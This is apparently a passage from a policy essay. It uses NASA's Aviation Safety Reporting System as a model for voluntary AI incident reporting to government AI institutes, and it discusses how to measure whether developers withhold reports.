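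The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend pilots' licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, and the FAA still pays for most of it.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and share the lesson with the FAA and the industry. The FAA is not allowed to use the report in enforcement.

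The sender also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way. It can still record a violation but won't fine the person or suspend their licence, on these conditions:

1. The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
2. The violation was inadvertent.
3. It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
4. The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

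NASA doesn't keep reports of crimes and accidents confidential. It passes them to the authorities with the sender's name.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year and has collected more than two million in total. That is good evidence that many people will report their own mistakes to a separate body under clear rules. Protection from penalties, easier electronic filing and reports forwarded by airlines all contributed to the growth, so it can't be credited to the separation alone. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a danger is, because people choose what to send.

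A later aviation scheme complicates the argument for separation. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline staff report safety problems to a committee that usually includes their employer, their union and an inspector from the regulator, the FAA. Staff use the scheme despite the FAA's involvement because a written agreement limits what the agency can do with their reports. Binding limits on how officials use information may therefore matter as much as who receives it.

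The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a detailed description of a new ability could identify the developer. Pilots' mistakes also tend to repeat, so a short anonymous account can be useful, whereas CAISI often needs the model itself. The FAA can promise not to penalise a pilot because it controls the penalty. A developer would need promises from at least the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the FTC, and Trump's February order shows that a president can override all of them.

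The system would be easier to copy for reports from individual employees than for reports from companies. An engineer who saw a colleague switch off a monitor could report it to a neutral body, which could combine it with similar reports from other companies before telling CAISI. Many companies run such monitors, so the report wouldn't necessarily identify the engineer's employer.

### What nobody has measured

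Neither AISI nor CAISI has published how many failures developers report voluntarily, how serious those failures are or how soon the reports arrive. No public study compares developers' candour before and after an institute formed ties with an intelligence agency. The California court found that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and it cited a brief from 38 AI workers who feared a chilling effect on professional debate. But that finding concerns public speech, and the court reached it by applying a legal test, not by measuring whether people said less.

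Silence caused by intelligence ties should look different from silence with other causes.

| Cause of silence | What developers would withhold most | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence ties | Unknown software flaws and surveillance abilities, which an agency could use | Developers report these to bodies without such ties but not to AISI or CAISI |
| Fear of regulators | Failed safeguards and harm to customers | Reports fall after subpoenas or export controls, whether or not the institute has intelligence ties |
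| Fear of rivals | Training methods and plans for unreleased models | Developers share these in private meetings but not in industry groups |

Comparing AISI with CAISI would be a start, but both have intelligence ties, and AISI also has more staff and a steadier relationship with its government. Following one institute over time would be more informative, especially if a new agreement with an agency took effect when no regulator was doing anything unusual. The summer of 2026 is a poor period for this because the NSA's new role and the Fable 5 restriction came within ten days of each other.

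The FTC's subpoenas could allow a better study. If the companies comply, the commission will have internal records of incidents, including some that nobody reported. An auditor with access to those records and to CAISI's files could work out what share of incidents each company had reported, how quickly, and whether the share fell after particular events. GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general could do this and publish only the totals. They would have to promise that the FTC couldn't use the results to choose whom to prosecute, or the study would give developers another reason not to report incidents.
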